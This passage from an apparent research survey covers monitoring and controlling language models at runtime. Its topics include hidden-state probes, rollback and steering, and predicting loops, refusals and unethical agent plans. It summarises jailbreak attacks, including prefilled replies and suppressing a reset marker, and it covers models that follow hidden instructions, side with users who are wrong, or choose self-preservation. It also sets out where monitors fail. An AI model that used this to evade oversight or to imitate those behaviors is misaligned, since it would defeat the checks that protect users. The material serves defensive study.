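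The two results are compatible if the best rollback length depends on how late the alarm is. A monitor that detects a sudden change at the token where it happens needs to delete only that token, while one that detects a false answer after ten tokens has to delete all ten. An operator could measure the delay on labeled responses and set the rollback to cover most of it, with some margin for errors in the labels.

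Some systems go back to a natural boundary, such as the start of a statement or step, instead of a preset distance. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) describes a code generator that runs checks after each statement and goes back to the place the error message identifies. If two attempts there fail, the generator uses the model's uncertainty to look for the cause elsewhere. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests a probe on multi-step problems. One strategy it tries is to regenerate the step before the one where the probe fires, because the wrong value may have come from there.

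Backtracking helps only if the second attempt can turn out differently. The code generator always picks the most probable token, so it would repeat the error from the same starting text. To prevent this, it lowers the probability of continuations that have already failed. FASB changes the outcome by steering. Both approaches need a limit on retries, and the code generator stops once it has used twice the normal number of tokens.

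### Why late steering is difficult

If an answer begins with a false statement, the most probable continuation often supports that statement. Steering changes the current hidden state, but the false statement remains in the context and affects every later token.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tried to measure how hard it is to recover from a wrong start. The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and prompts that it sometimes completed correctly and sometimes not. For example, it might complete "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly with Naypyidaw or incorrectly with Yangon. In 23 of the 25 prompts analyzed, the correct and incorrect completions diverged at the first generated token.

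Akarlar then copied a hidden state from a correct run into a false one, at a single layer and a single token, and let the model continue. At the best of the 28 layers, this repaired 33% of the false answers. The reverse copy, from a false run into a correct one, spoiled up to 88% of the correct answers. Averaged over all layers, copying repaired 16% of false answers and spoiled 69% of correct ones. Akarlar concludes that hallucinations are easy to trigger and hard to correct.

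The low repair rate is fairly convincing, but the difference between the two directions is less so, because Akarlar doesn't report how often a correct run turned false without any change to its hidden states. This could be common, since the model answered the test prompts correctly only 10% of the time when it started over.

The evidence on timing is weaker still. In one test, repairs succeeded 29% of the time at the first token after the split and 12.5% two tokens later. In another, repairs succeeded 12.5% of the time when they covered one token and 33% when they covered four. But each figure comes from only 24 trials. When the study ran one of these repairs four times at the same layer and token, it succeeded 12.5%, 21%, 29% and 33% of the time. Chance could therefore explain both trends.

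Steering can also fail because the best place to detect a fault isn't the best place to correct it. In *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, layer 14 detected errors better than layer 16 (AUROC 0.72 versus 0.65). But correcting at layer 14 left accuracy at 29%, about the same as no correction, while correcting at layer 16 raised it to 44%. Akarlar found a direction in the hidden states that identified hallucinations with about 80% accuracy, but removing it didn't prevent them, and the signal reappeared within two or three steps. Because a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where steering will work, operators should choose the layer and direction by testing the corrected output.

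Late steering works better when the goal is to change what the model does next. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) steered three 32-billion-parameter models in the middle of their reasoning, just after the model had proposed an answer. Steering toward confidence shortened the remaining reasoning by about 1,300 tokens on average, and steering away from it added about 2,500. Accuracy hardly changed. The models usually proposed the same answer several times, so the steering only had to affect whether they kept checking it and didn't have to overcome a false statement.

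### Marking the error instead of deleting it

Faulty text in the context does less damage if the model treats it as a mistake. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that checks mathematical claims while the model continues to write. When a check fails, the system keeps the faulty step but deletes everything after it. It then adds a sentence in the model's own voice with a description of the error, the correct values and a promise to redo the step. The model continues from there, and the system makes at most three such corrections per question.

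This approach also works well when detection is delayed. A 20-token delay wastes only the work of generating those tokens, since the system returns to the end of the faulty step in any case. But the approach needs a checker that can identify what is wrong. A program can do this by comparing the two sides of an equation, while a probe normally gives only a score.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to false factual claims. Probes locate a doubtful claim, and the model inserts a correction or retraction right after it. This can help even after a reader has seen the claim, but not after a program has acted on the text. It is one of the few useful responses for a system that streams every token immediately.

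### Models trained to start over

Zhang and colleagues use models that emit a reset marker and start over after an unsafe opening. They leave the rejected text in the context during the second attempt and suggest that it may even help the model write a safer reply.

Training had two stages. In the first, the models saw examples of an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe reply. This had little effect, and Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the unsafe prompts. In the second, the models learned from pairs of replies to prefer resetting after an unsafe opening and to avoid resetting after a safe one. Llama-3-8B then reset on 50% of the unsafe prompts, and 1.5% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of unsafe replies fell from 10.8% to 6.1%.

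Starting over was particularly effective when an attacker wrote the beginning of the reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that," and the model had to continue from it. This attack succeeded 85% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 2.6% of the time against the model trained to reset. Other attacks were harder to stop. The success rate fell from 84% to 37% for an attack that rewrites the prompt in the style of human jailbreaks, and from 73% to 21% for one designed to stop the model from producing the reset marker.

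Many of the resets were unnecessary. The ordinary Llama model gave unsafe replies to about one prompt in 20, while the trained model reset on half of them. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the models sometimes discard safe text. On these prompts, resets reduced useful output per second by about 12%. Making the marker slightly less probable recovered most of this loss and kept safety at a similar level. On ordinary tasks, the models almost never reset.

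Training a model to backtrack can also make it worse at other tasks, depending on the data. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of general ability, but *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* reports that a model trained on data from an earlier method, BSAFE, performed much worse on general requests than a normally trained model.

### Can early hidden states show whether steering will work?

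A system that steers after an alarm must check whether the steering is working, and waiting for the finished reply would add a long delay. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested whether the first few steered tokens are enough to tell. They generated 1.4 million steered replies with three small models, covering 150 target behaviors, 50 prompts and a range of steering strengths. A language model sorted each reply into one of three groups: too little steering, successful steering, or so much steering that the reply became incoherent.

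Only 11% to 23% of the steering attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. These figures include many attempts at strengths that were clearly too low or too high, so a well-tuned system would do better. But the range of useful strengths differed greatly between behaviors, and for some it was very narrow. A strength that works for one kind of deviation may do nothing for another, or ruin the text.

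To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues compared the hidden states at the first, second, fourth and sixth tokens with those the same text produces without steering, and trained a set of decision trees on the differences. The predictor's macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights the three groups equally) was about 0.8 on new prompts for behaviors seen in training, with the steering method whose outcomes it predicted better. It was about 0.7 on new behaviors.

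The first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the predictor's feature importance, but they were two of only four positions sampled, so an even split would have given them 50%. The predictor was best at detecting excessive steering, identifying 87% to 93% of cases. It was less reliable on successful steering and misclassified 20% to 37% of those cases as too little steering.

A rollback system could use such a predictor to abandon a bad attempt after six tokens, or 0.12 seconds at 50 tokens per second, and try another strength. Fan and colleagues used theirs to search for a good strength before generating the full reply. Their search found a working strength almost as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. But they steered each reply from its first token, so nobody has shown that the predictor works after a fault has begun. Some replies in their data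 were incoherent, so monitors also need to account for steering that replaces one fault with another.

### Halting and regenerating

Stopping a reply is enough when no continuation would be acceptable. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) describes a probe that can stop or modify an unsafe reply before it is complete. The probe reads a single middle layer and takes less than a millisecond per token. It reproduces most decisions of a strong guard model with far less computation. Harm can still occur, because the probe also learns the guard model's mistakes and the user may already have read part of the reply.

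Halting a model because of a fault in otherwise useful work can waste that work. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning models that get stuck repeating themselves. A linear probe checks the hidden state at the end of each paragraph for repetition. After two repetitive paragraphs in a row, the system cuts the text, adds a short prompt to continue and gives the model a fixed number of tokens to finish its answer.

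The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with some randomness in the choice of tokens (a temperature of 0.6).

| Test | No intervention | Cut only | Cut and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.8% | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.8% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 37.9% | 29.2% | 37.9% |
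| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4% | 42.9% | 43.4% |

Cutting the text lowered accuracy by up to 12 points, and letting the model continue recovered almost all of the loss. Part of the loss probably came from cutting off models that would have stopped repeating by themselves. On MATH-500, only 22% of the paragraphs after the cutting point were repetitive at this temperature, compared with 90% at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token.

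The savings depended on temperature in the same way. The method shortened responses by 25% to 57% at temperature 0, with little change in accuracy, and by 1% to 27% at 0.6. Some models fell back into repetition after the rescue, so the fixed limit on the second attempt is important. A detection delay of two paragraphs matters little here because a loop can run for thousands of tokens.

Stopping rules also need to be compared with a simple limit on length. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) tested rules that end a model's reasoning early while keeping the risk of losing a correct answer below 5%. Four rules based on single signals, such as the model's confidence, together saved less than a fixed token limit in 13 of 15 settings. The models were sometimes confident about wrong answers, so the rules needed strict thresholds and rarely stopped the reasoning. A rule that learned from several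 signals saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed limit in four mathematics settings.

### What holding back output costs in a chat

Rollback protects the user only if the faulty text hasn't left the server. Judging the finished answer and then restarting scored slightly higher than the standard FASB method on both measures, so detecting the deviation early didn't improve quality when the system could hold back the whole answer. Early detection did save time. When the system holds back the whole answer at 50 tokens per second, the user waits one second for a 50-token answer, or two if the system restarts, and 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer, or 40 with a restart.

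For long answers, a partial buffer causes less delay than a full one. The earlier extrapolation from Itkin's data gave a detection delay of about 24 tokens under a strict false-alarm limit. If the intervention takes two more tokens to work, the buffer must hold 26 tokens, which delays the first word by 0.52 seconds regardless of the answer's length. After that, the text arrives at normal speed.

A chat service could avoid even this delay by displaying text more slowly than the model generates it. People read about four words per second, or five to six tokens. Suppose the server generates 50 tokens per second but displays only ten, which is still faster than people read. When the user sees token n, the model has generated 5n tokens, so 4n are waiting in the buffer. The buffer covers a lag of 26 tokens from the seventh token onward, so only faults in the first six can reach the reader. However,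 a 400-token answer would take 40 seconds to appear in full instead of eight, which would annoy people who skim or want to copy a block of code.

Another option is to hold text only when something looks wrong. *TrajGuard* continuously computes a lightweight risk score from hidden states and runs a slower check only when the risk stays high over several tokens. A service built this way could stream most replies without delay and pause only the suspicious ones, but users would still see any tokens released before the pause.

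### What holding back output costs for an agent

An agent's tool call is easier to delay, since it does nothing until the software executes it. Suppose an agent writes a 60-token command and the monitor needs 26 tokens to detect a fault. If the fault begins with the first token, the alarm comes before the command is complete, and the system can block it without adding any delay. If the fault begins in the last 20 tokens, the monitor won't have enough evidence when the command ends. Holding the call doesn't produce more evidence, because the model writes nothing further until it gets the result. The extra time only allows a slower, more accurate check of the same text.

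Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls in a session and writes 300 tokens before each, and the writing takes 300 seconds in total. The slowest guard model mentioned earlier takes 1.43 seconds per check, so checking every call would add 72 seconds, or 24%. If a probe sends the guard only the most suspicious 10% of calls, the checks would add about seven seconds, or 2.4%. The actual percentages would be lower because the tools also take time to run.

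The operator can reduce the delay further by holding only the calls that are hard to undo, such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment. A search or a read from a local file could usually run immediately. But a request to read a web page can send private data to an outside server in the page's address, so the list of calls that skip the check has to be short and specific.

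## Can hidden states reveal a deviation before it appears in the text?

Every response in the previous section had to deal with faulty text the model had already written. An alarm before the fault starts would leave nothing to delete or steer around. Probes can provide such alarms for repetition loops on some models. There is less evidence for other faults, and the randomness in how a model picks its words limits how early any monitor can predict a fault with certainty.

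### How to measure a warning

De Negri and colleagues designed PREWARN, a test for early warnings that works for any failure with an annotated onset. The researcher first sets the monitor's threshold on validation data, choosing the lowest value that keeps errors within a set limit, and doesn't change it afterward. The monitor then runs on new responses. The researcher compares its alarms with the onsets and scores response classification, failure detection and early warning separately.

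An evaluation needs an onset to distinguish a warning from a late detection. It also needs a fixed threshold, because otherwise a researcher could lower the threshold until almost every failure had an early alarm. Earlier evaluations usually lacked one of the two or gave no separate credit for warnings. For example, the evaluation of StreamGuard, a monitor that forecasts harm from partial text, counts an alarm as timely if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so a warning and a slightly late detection score the same.

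De Negri and colleagues applied PREWARN to repetition loops in three small open models. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts on mathematics, programming, medicine and other subjects, at a temperature of 0.7. Between 3% and 9% of the responses in the main test set fell into a loop. The researchers allowed false alarms on up to 5% of healthy responses.

### Warnings before repetition loops

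The main monitors were linear probes on the models' ordinary hidden states. De Negri and colleagues call them frozen probes because the model stays unchanged while the probe is trained. The table compares them with a text rule that measures how many recent phrases repeat earlier ones, and with random alarms with the same budget. Each percentage is the share of looping responses on which a monitor raised an alarm.

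| | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses tested | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| Frozen probe: first alarm before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Frozen probe: median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| Text rule: first alarm before the onset | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Text rule: median first alarm | 148 tokens after | 231 tokens after | 192 tokens after |
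| Random alarms: first alarm before the onset | 25% | 34% | 17% |

On Apertus and Llama, the probe raised an alarm before most loops began. At 50 tokens per second, the median lead time was about three seconds, far longer than the dead times discussed earlier. On Mistral, the probe mainly detected loops that had already started, although its median alarm still came 84 tokens sooner than the text rule's.

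Random alarms do fairly well in this comparison because they can land anywhere in a response, including before the loop. But they went off in only about a third of the looping responses, while the probes flagged at least 99%. Random alarms gave advance warning of only 6% to 10% of all loops.

None of the six untrained rules in the study warned much more often than random alarms. Rules that detect repeated text have little to detect until the loop completes its first cycle. Rules based on the model's confidence have the same problem, because confidence rises only once the model starts copying the previous cycle.

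The probes on Apertus and Llama also flagged a larger share of tokens as the loop approached. On Apertus, the probe flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before the onset and 6% of earlier ones. The figures for Llama were 9% and 3%. On Mistral, the probe flagged 3% of the last 256 tokens and 5% of earlier ones, so it gave no sign of an approaching loop.

Mistral's loops may leave less time for a warning because they start earlier. On Mistral, the rule that fires only at the 4,096-token limit raised its alarm a median of 3,688 tokens after the onset, which puts the median onset near token 408. The same calculation gives about token 820 for Apertus and 1,138 for Llama.

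De Negri and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters (small add-on weights) in the layers below the probe. These adapted probes flagged at least twice as many of the last 256 tokens before the onset as the unadapted probes did. However, with the probe at the same layer, the share of loops with an early first alarm rose only from 66% to 70% on Apertus and from 26% to 31% on Mistral. Most of the extra flags fell in responses that already had a warning. An adapted probe also needs a second pass through the adapted layers, so it loses part of a probe's main advantage, which is that it needs little extra computation.

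### Why AUROC hid the differences

All three frozen probes had an AUROC above 0.99. This AUROC uses only the highest token score in each response, and in a looping response that score usually occurs deep inside the loop. It therefore does not measure when the first alarm occurs.

De Negri and colleagues rearranged the scores of three probes on Apertus and showed that the same AUROC can go with very different rates of early alarms. When they shuffled the scores within each response, high scores were spread throughout it, and the first alarm came before 95% to 96% of the loops. When they kept only the highest score and set all others to the minimum, the first alarm came before only 1% to 2% of the loops. The AUROC was the same in both cases because each response kept its highest score. Neither version is a usable monitor. Shuffling, for example, moves scores from inside the loop to the beginning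 of the response.

AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing a probe. On Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but the share of tokens just before the onset that were flagged was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. At layer 15, a developer selecting by AUROC would have picked a frozen probe over an adapted one that flagged 3.4 times as many of those tokens.

In a similar case from medicine, Kamran and colleagues (cited by De Negri and colleagues) evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47, about chance level, on those made before clinicians had ordered the first tests or treatments. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

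### Unfamiliar prompts and stricter budgets

De Negri and colleagues kept two sources of prompts, one on competitive programming and one on medical reasoning, out of training and calibration. The frozen probes gave warnings much less often on these prompts. The table shows the share of loops with a first alarm before the onset, along with results for other budgets on the familiar sources.

| Frozen probe | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
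|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources, 10% budget | 75% | 72% | 38% |
| Familiar sources, 5% budget | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Familiar sources, 1% budget | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| New sources, threshold from the 5% budget | 46% | 20% | 12% |

The results on new sources look very much like those for a 1% budget. Although the threshold was set for 5%, the probes raised alarms on less than 1% of the healthy responses from these sources. Scores on the new sources seem to have been lower overall, which made a moderate threshold very strict. If so, recalibrating the threshold on those sources might recover some of the warnings. Without recalibration, an operator would see few false alarms and might not notice that most of the warnings had disappeared too.

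The adapted probes performed better on average, but unevenly. On Apertus, the better one warned before all 24 loops from the new sources, with a median lead time of 632 tokens. On Llama, an adapted probe warned before 95% of the loops on programming prompts but only 2% of those on medical prompts, so an average over sources can hide a near-total failure on one of them.

### Does the probe just measure length?

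On Apertus and Llama, loops typically begin later than healthy responses end. A response still running at token 1,000 is therefore more likely to loop, regardless of its content. A probe could learn to estimate how long a response has been running and flag it when it gets long. On healthy responses, all the probes did flag more tokens the longer the response ran.

The rise in flags before the onset could be an effect of length, since tokens closer to the onset also come later in the response. The adapted probes on Apertus provide stronger evidence of an early signal. More than a thousand tokens before the onset, they already flagged a larger share of looping responses than of healthy responses at any of the first 2,048 positions, a difference that length can't easily explain. On Llama, long healthy responses reached the same level as looping ones, so length may account for part of the signal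 there.

A direct test would compare the probes with an alarm that fires at a fixed length, set so that only 5% of healthy responses reach it. The study's length rule can't be used for this because it fires only at token 4,096, long after the loops have begun. If a fixed-length alarm fired before nearly as many of Llama's loops as the probe did, the operator could use the simpler rule.

### Loops in reasoning models

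*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports longer warning times in models that reason at length before answering. These models sometimes repeat whole sentences, usually after getting stuck. They keep starting new attempts with words such as "But" and "Wait," and the attempts gradually become identical.

Their monitor averages the last layer's hidden states over each sentence and computes a linear score. It subtracts the average score on normal reasoning and adds up the differences with the CUSUM rule described earlier. It raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

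Across eight models, the alarm came before the repetition in 64% to 76% of looping responses, with an average lead time of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. But the monitor also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. When it did not require several sentences in a row, the alarm came before 72% to 86% of the loops, and the false alarm rate was 40% to 62%.

The hidden states probably do give some warning of loops. Random alarms would precede only about 24% to 34% of loops, the same as the false-alarm rate, if the text before a loop were as long as a normal response. But these false-alarm rates are five to seven times the limit that De Negri and colleagues used. The test sets also contained about as many loops as normal responses, whereas loops are rare in ordinary use.

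The long lead times are partly due to a later definition of onset. De Negri and colleagues place the onset at the start of the first pass through the loop, while Duan and colleagues place it where the text starts to repeat. In one example that Duan and colleagues analyzed in detail, the model was already repeating the same ideas in different words before it began to repeat itself exactly. One could reasonably say that the reasoning had gone wrong by then, which would make the alarm an early detection rather than a forecast. The difference hardly matters to an operator who wants to save computation, because stopping the model at either point avoids the long loop.

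### Forecasting a decision

Loops build up gradually, so early signs of them are unsurprising. A choice to comply with or refuse a request may have fewer early signs. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) tested whether hidden states reveal such choices while the model is still reasoning.

A finished response shows only what the model did, so they first had to measure how likely each outcome was along the way:

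1. They let the model write a complete response and split it into sentences.
2. After each sentence, they had the model continue from that point ten times.
3. They took the share of continuations that showed the behavior as its probability at that sentence.
4. They trained a linear probe to predict this probability from a middle layer's hidden state at the end of the sentence.

This resampling is far too slow to use as a monitor because a response of 50 sentences requires 500 continuations. The probe uses only the hidden state, so resampling is needed only to collect the training data.

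The experiments covered six behaviors in four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three tests used free-form answers to measure whether a model complied with questionable requests, followed instructions hidden in a document, or sided with a user who was in the wrong. The other three used multiple-choice questions about short-term rewards, self-preservation and wealth.

The probes were 64% to 91% accurate at predicting whether the behavior was more likely than not to occur. Accuracy was above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behavior. The estimated probability was typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 for the free answers and 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice questions.

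Some of this error comes from the labels. If the true probability is 0.5, the share among ten continuations will differ from it by an average of 0.12 by chance. The probes may therefore be better than their scores suggest, especially on the free answers.

The accuracy figures can overstate how well the probes predict, because high accuracy is easy to achieve when a behavior is rare. The model gpt-oss-20b gave wealth-seeking answers only 8% of the time, so always predicting that it wouldn't would usually be right. The probes' probability estimates are more informative, and they beat a constant guess of the average in every setting. These results show that hidden states contain information about future behavior, but not how many useful warnings a monitor could give, because Kortukov and colleagues didn't set a limit on false alarms.

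### Detection features and prediction features

Most probes learn from text that already shows the behavior. Kortukov and colleagues tested whether such a probe can also predict the behavior before it appears. They trained a second linear probe on the same responses, using only the hidden states from the final answers, where the model had already complied or refused.

This probe was much worse at predicting the outcome from the reasoning for all six behaviors. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answer. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent behavior already in the text differently from behavior still to come. They call the first representations detection features and the second prediction features. They also use the predictions to choose between candidate sentences during generation.

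A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the second probe's training included no reasoning text, which reads quite differently from a final answer. The probe might have done poorly on reasoning even if the model represented present and future behavior identically. Training both probes on reasoning, one to recognize what the text already shows and the other to predict the outcome, would separate the two explanations.

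Either way, a developer can't turn a detector into a forecaster just by lowering its threshold. The detector's scores may be low before the onset because it wasn't trained to recognize an approaching failure. In the study by De Negri and colleagues, a frozen probe on Apertus raised its first alarm before 54% of the loops when its positive labels started at the onset, and before 66% when they started 256 tokens earlier, with the rest of the training essentially the same.

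### Choices the model has not made yet

Even a perfect probe can't always predict what a model will do, because the prompt often doesn't determine it. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses to every prompt. Depending on the model and behavior, between 23% and 88% of the prompts produced some responses that showed the behavior and some that didn't.

In one example, a model wrote two responses to the same questionable request. One began with "Okay, so I need to" and the other with "Alright, so I need to." After the first sentence, the estimated probability that the model would comply was 70% in the first response and 40% in the second. Each estimate comes from ten continuations, so the difference could be chance, but the example still illustrates a limit on prediction.

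Suppose that the two figures are exact and that the model opens with each word half of the time. Before the first word, the probability of compliance is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

Before the first word, a perfect monitor would report a 55% chance of compliance. If it had to predict the outcome, it would predict compliance and be right 55% of the time. After the first word, it would predict compliance for "Okay" and be right 70% of the time, and predict refusal for "Alright" and be right 60% of the time, which averages to 65%. This ten-point gain is possible only once the model has sampled the word.

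The same holds at every token:

P(failure now) = Σ p(v) × P(failure after v)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v, and p(v) is the probability that the model picks v. The hidden state can contain everything on the right-hand side, but not which token the model will pick. The serving software picks it with a random number, and the hidden state holds no information about that number. A bigger probe or more training data can't get around this.

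This limit does not apply at a temperature of 0, where the prompt determines the whole response. Duan and colleagues tested their monitor at this temperature, so their loops were in principle fully predictable, while De Negri and colleagues' tests involved real randomness. A probe can still fail at a temperature of 0, because predicting the response may take as much computation as generating it.

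The amount of warning a monitor can give depends on how the fault develops. In Akarlar's experiments, described earlier, correct and incorrect answers usually split at the first generated token. If sampling one token decides whether the model names the right city, a monitor can estimate the risk of an error beforehand but can't identify which responses will be wrong. A loop usually follows hundreds of tokens of increasingly stuck text. No single token decides whether the loop occurs, and the risk can become high well before it starts.

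Some false alarms are therefore unavoidable. If a monitor warns whenever the true risk reaches 70%, up to 30% of its warnings will be for responses that turn out fine, even if every risk estimate is exact.

### What the prompt already reveals

Some outcomes are nearly certain before the model writes anything. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Each probe makes a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold, which they set so that at least 90% of the predictions on validation data are correct. If the confidence doesn't pass the threshold, the model answers normally.

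The share of prompts on which the probes for Llama-3.1-8B were confident enough varied widely:

| Behavior to predict | Prompts with a confident prediction |
|---|---|
| Refusing malicious requests | 83% |
| Declining unanswerable questions | over 15% and 44% on two data sets |
| Breaking a required JSON format | over 8% on two data sets, none on a third |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | typically about 4% |

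The confident predictions about refusals and unanswerable questions were right more than 90% of the time, and those about the JSON format at least 84% of the time. These figures combine predictions of success and failure, so the false-alarm rate can't be worked out from them. If 95% of replies follow the format, a probe that always predicts success is right 95% of the time and never gives a warning. An operator needs to know how often the probe is right when it predicts a failure.

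Ashok and May also used probes to skip the model's explanations on 27 classification data sets. When the probe was confident about the answer the model would eventually give, the system returned that answer immediately. This reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points on any data set. The probes were slightly less accurate when the model's output was longer, which fits the argument about randomness, since a longer output leaves more choices to be made.

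The probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't find information the model lacks. A confidently wrong model may have the same kind of hidden state as one that is right. Waiting for more tokens may not help detect such errors either.

### Harm that is not obvious from the words

*AERIC* (2026) describes a probe-based monitor for harmful replies that sound polite, such as dangerous medical advice in a supportive tone. One part of it forecasts harm over a very short horizon. During training, the positive tokens are the first harmful token and the 16 before it. The monitor combines three linear scores:

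score = hazard − α × safety + β × drift

The hazard term is the forecast. The safety term measures signs that the reply is responsible, so that an emotional but appropriate reply doesn't trigger an alarm. The drift term measures whether the hidden state has moved away from the prompt in the direction typical of unsafe replies. The constants α and β weight the safety and drift terms. The monitor then smooths the result, giving each new score a weight of 30%.

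With Qwen3-8B, *AERIC* reports an AUROC of 0.71 on a set of unsafe conversations and 0.86 on a set of harmful advice, compared with 0.68 and 0.82 for a specialized streaming guard. But these figures use the score at the end of each response, so they measure how well the monitor judges finished text. On harmful advice, the hazard score alone reached 0.69, and adding the safety score raised it to 0.84. Much of the monitor's accuracy on this set therefore came from evidence that a reply was safe rather than from the forecast.

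A second test measured how early the monitor fired when the model was given openly harmful requests and told not to refuse. The threshold allowed alarms on 10% of safe responses in the calibration data. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the monitor had fired on 58% of Qwen3-8B's replies by the eighth token and on 64% by the 64th. On another collection, the figures were 64% and 68%.

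About nine out of ten of these alarms came within the first eight tokens of the reply, so the monitor was probably responding mostly to the request, which a probe on the prompt could do sooner. The test also had no annotated onsets and no safe replies, so it can't show how many alarms were real warnings or how often the monitor would interrupt harmless conversations. The 10% rate may not carry over to other data. In the loop study, a threshold set for 5% produced less than 1% on unfamiliar prompts, and the rate could just as easily exceed the target.

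### Agents that prepare something unethical

An agent can take many harmless-looking steps before it does anything wrong, which gives a monitor more time. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can use that time. It contains 1,000 short action sequences in pairs that share a task. One sequence in each pair is ethical, and the other has a hidden unethical goal. In one example, an agent publishes admissions criteria, adjusts how much each criterion counts and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step is defensible on its own, but the agent is preparing to favor preselected candidates. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

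A linear probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B reached an F1 score of 0.774. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sequences that were unethical) and recall (the share of unethical sequences that the monitor flagged). Human readers reached 0.907, excluding annotators who scored below 0.3. Gemma3-27B, a smaller model that read the text and gave a verdict, reached 0.839.

The probe's score is less impressive than it looks. With equal numbers of ethical and unethical sequences, a monitor that flags every sequence scores 0.667, and two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma3-4B, also averaged 0.667. If the probe's precision and recall were equal, it would flag about 23% of the ethical sequences.

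Misbehavior is also much rarer in practice than in this test. *PreAct-Bench* recalculates the results of several language models as if 8% of sequences were unethical. Gemma3-27B missed 14% of the unethical sequences, and only 35% of its flags were correct, which implies false alarms on about 14% of the ethical ones. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical sequences. None of the models met the benchmark's fairly lenient standard, which requires missing at most 25% of unethical sequences with at least 70% of flags correct.

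The experiment also doesn't show whether an agent's own hidden states reveal its plans. GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences, and the probe read the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B as it processed them, so the probe could detect only what a reader can infer from the steps. The agent's hidden states might contain more, since its instructions include the hidden goal and it has to keep track of that goal to choose each step. To find out, researchers would have to record an open model's hidden states while it carries out such a task, and measure how many steps before the first unethical action a probe can flag the deviation.

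## How can a monitor act on a forecast?

A forecast gives the probability of a fault, but the system still has to choose whether to halt, steer, try a different sentence or carry on, and each has drawbacks. The simplest approach is to start the usual response when the warning comes instead of waiting to detect the fault. A more ambitious approach is to estimate the outcome of each option and choose the best. Engineers call this model predictive control, and it is common in industry.

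### Model predictive control

A predictive controller repeats the same short planning exercise at every step:

1. It measures the current state of the process.
2. It uses a model of the process to simulate the next H steps under different sequences of actions. H is called the horizon.
3. It adds up the cost of each simulated future and rejects any that break a constraint.
4. It carries out only the first action of the cheapest sequence.
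5. It measures the new state and plans again.

At time t, the controller therefore looks for the actions that minimize

cost(t+1) + cost(t+2) + … + cost(t+H)

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli et al., 2026) applies this method to a simulated social media platform. The state consists of the platform's harmful content, user activity and engagement. The actions range from doing nothing to banning a user. The cost grows with the squared distance of each quantity from its target. The paper also describes a constraint that would cap the total cost of interventions over the horizon.

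Discarding most of each plan lets the controller correct its forecasts. If the model was wrong about the first step, the next measurement shows the error and the new plan starts from the real state. Like a Smith predictor, the controller can also account for corrections that have not taken effect yet.

Each part has a counterpart in text generation:

| Part | Counterpart in text generation |
|---|---|
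| State | The text so far and its hidden states |
| Model of the process | The language model itself, or a cheaper substitute |
| Actions | Continue, steer, choose another sentence, roll back, halt |
| Horizon | The number of tokens or sentences the system looks ahead |
| Cost | Expected harm, lost quality and extra computation |
| Constraint | For example, steer at most half of the tokens |
| Replanning | After each token or sentence |

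The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes a simple kind of action in which the controller, at each step, either lets the model generate the next token or replaces it with a token of its own.

Suppose a harmful reply carries a penalty of 100 points. Steering the next sentence carries a penalty of 5 because it makes the text slightly worse, and halting carries a penalty of 40 because the user loses the answer.

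| Action | Forecast risk of harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 30% | 30 |
| Steer the next sentence | 10% | 15 |
| Halt | 0% | 40 |

The controller steers. Suppose that the risk is 4% after the next sentence and that more steering would reduce it to 2%. The penalty is then 4 points for continuing and 7 for steering, so the controller stops steering.

This requires a separate forecast for each action. Most of the probes described so far estimate only the risk if nobody intervenes, which is the first row of the table. That estimate is enough to trigger an alarm, but not to determine whether steering would help.

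### What rollouts cost

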